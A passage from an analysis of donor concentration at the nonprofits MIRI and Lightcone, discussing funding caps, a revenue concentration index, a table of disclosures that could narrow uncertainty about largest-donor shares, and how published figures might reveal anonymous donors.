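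Lightcone's break with Open Philanthropy is weaker evidence of independence, because the funder ended the relationship. Habryka wants to limit donations from employees of the leading AI companies to about 40 percent of Lightcone's funding. Keeping to that limit would be a better test, because Lightcone would have to turn money down, or at least raise more elsewhere, when it has little to spare.

Research on nonprofit finance provides little evidence for either side. Hung and Hager (2019), in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health*, combined the results of 40 studies and found that charities with more varied revenue were in slightly better financial health. But such studies mostly compare kinds of revenue rather than donors, and a charity's financial health doesn't show whether it is free to disagree with a donor.

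An index of concentration across kinds of revenue can be misleading for MIRI. In 2021 contributions made up at least 95 percent of its revenue, so the index would be at least 0.90. In 2024 contributions made up 39 percent and interest and dividends about 41 percent, so the index would be between 0.32 and 0.36. The index would fall only because donations had dropped to their lowest level in 15 years, but the change would make MIRI look far more diversified.

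### What the charities could disclose without naming anyone

MIRI and Lightcone could narrow most of these ranges and still protect their donors' names.

| Disclosure | Uncertainty it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Whether the $2.9 million donor is related to another large donor to MIRI | Largest-donor share of 61% or 79% |
| Whether an effective altruist institution paid or advised on that gift | Effective altruist share of 71% or 89%, if Tallinn counts |
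| The number and total of anonymous gifts to MIRI's campaign | The true donor count |
| The largest donor's share of each Lightcone campaign | Ranges of 7% to about 90% and 3% to about 92% |
| Cash from Tallinn to Lightcone in 2025, apart from money he withheld | His share of 11% to 42% |

The charities would need to group gifts by person before calculating any of this, combining each donor's gifts with those from their spouse, foundations they control and their donor-advised funds. MIRI could also repeat the breakdown by gift size that it published for its 2017 campaign, which remains the most informative donor report either organization has produced.

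Leaving out names does not always protect anonymity. If MIRI published a concentration index of 0.64 for its recent money, readers could work out that Moskovitz had almost certainly given the $2.9 million, whereas from an index of 0.42 they could tell only that he had not. If a charity published the index only when it was harmless, readers could infer the answer from its absence. Publishing the largest donor's share every year in broad bands, such as 25 to 50 percent or 50 to 75 percent, would reduce the risk of identifying a donor but not remove it, because there are so few large donors.

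Neither charity can group gifts by donor when it doesn't know who gave them. Each could still publish the total of these gifts, which would limit the possible error in its largest donor's share. If they made up $200,000 of MIRI's $16.3 million, they could raise that share by at most 1.2 percentage points.
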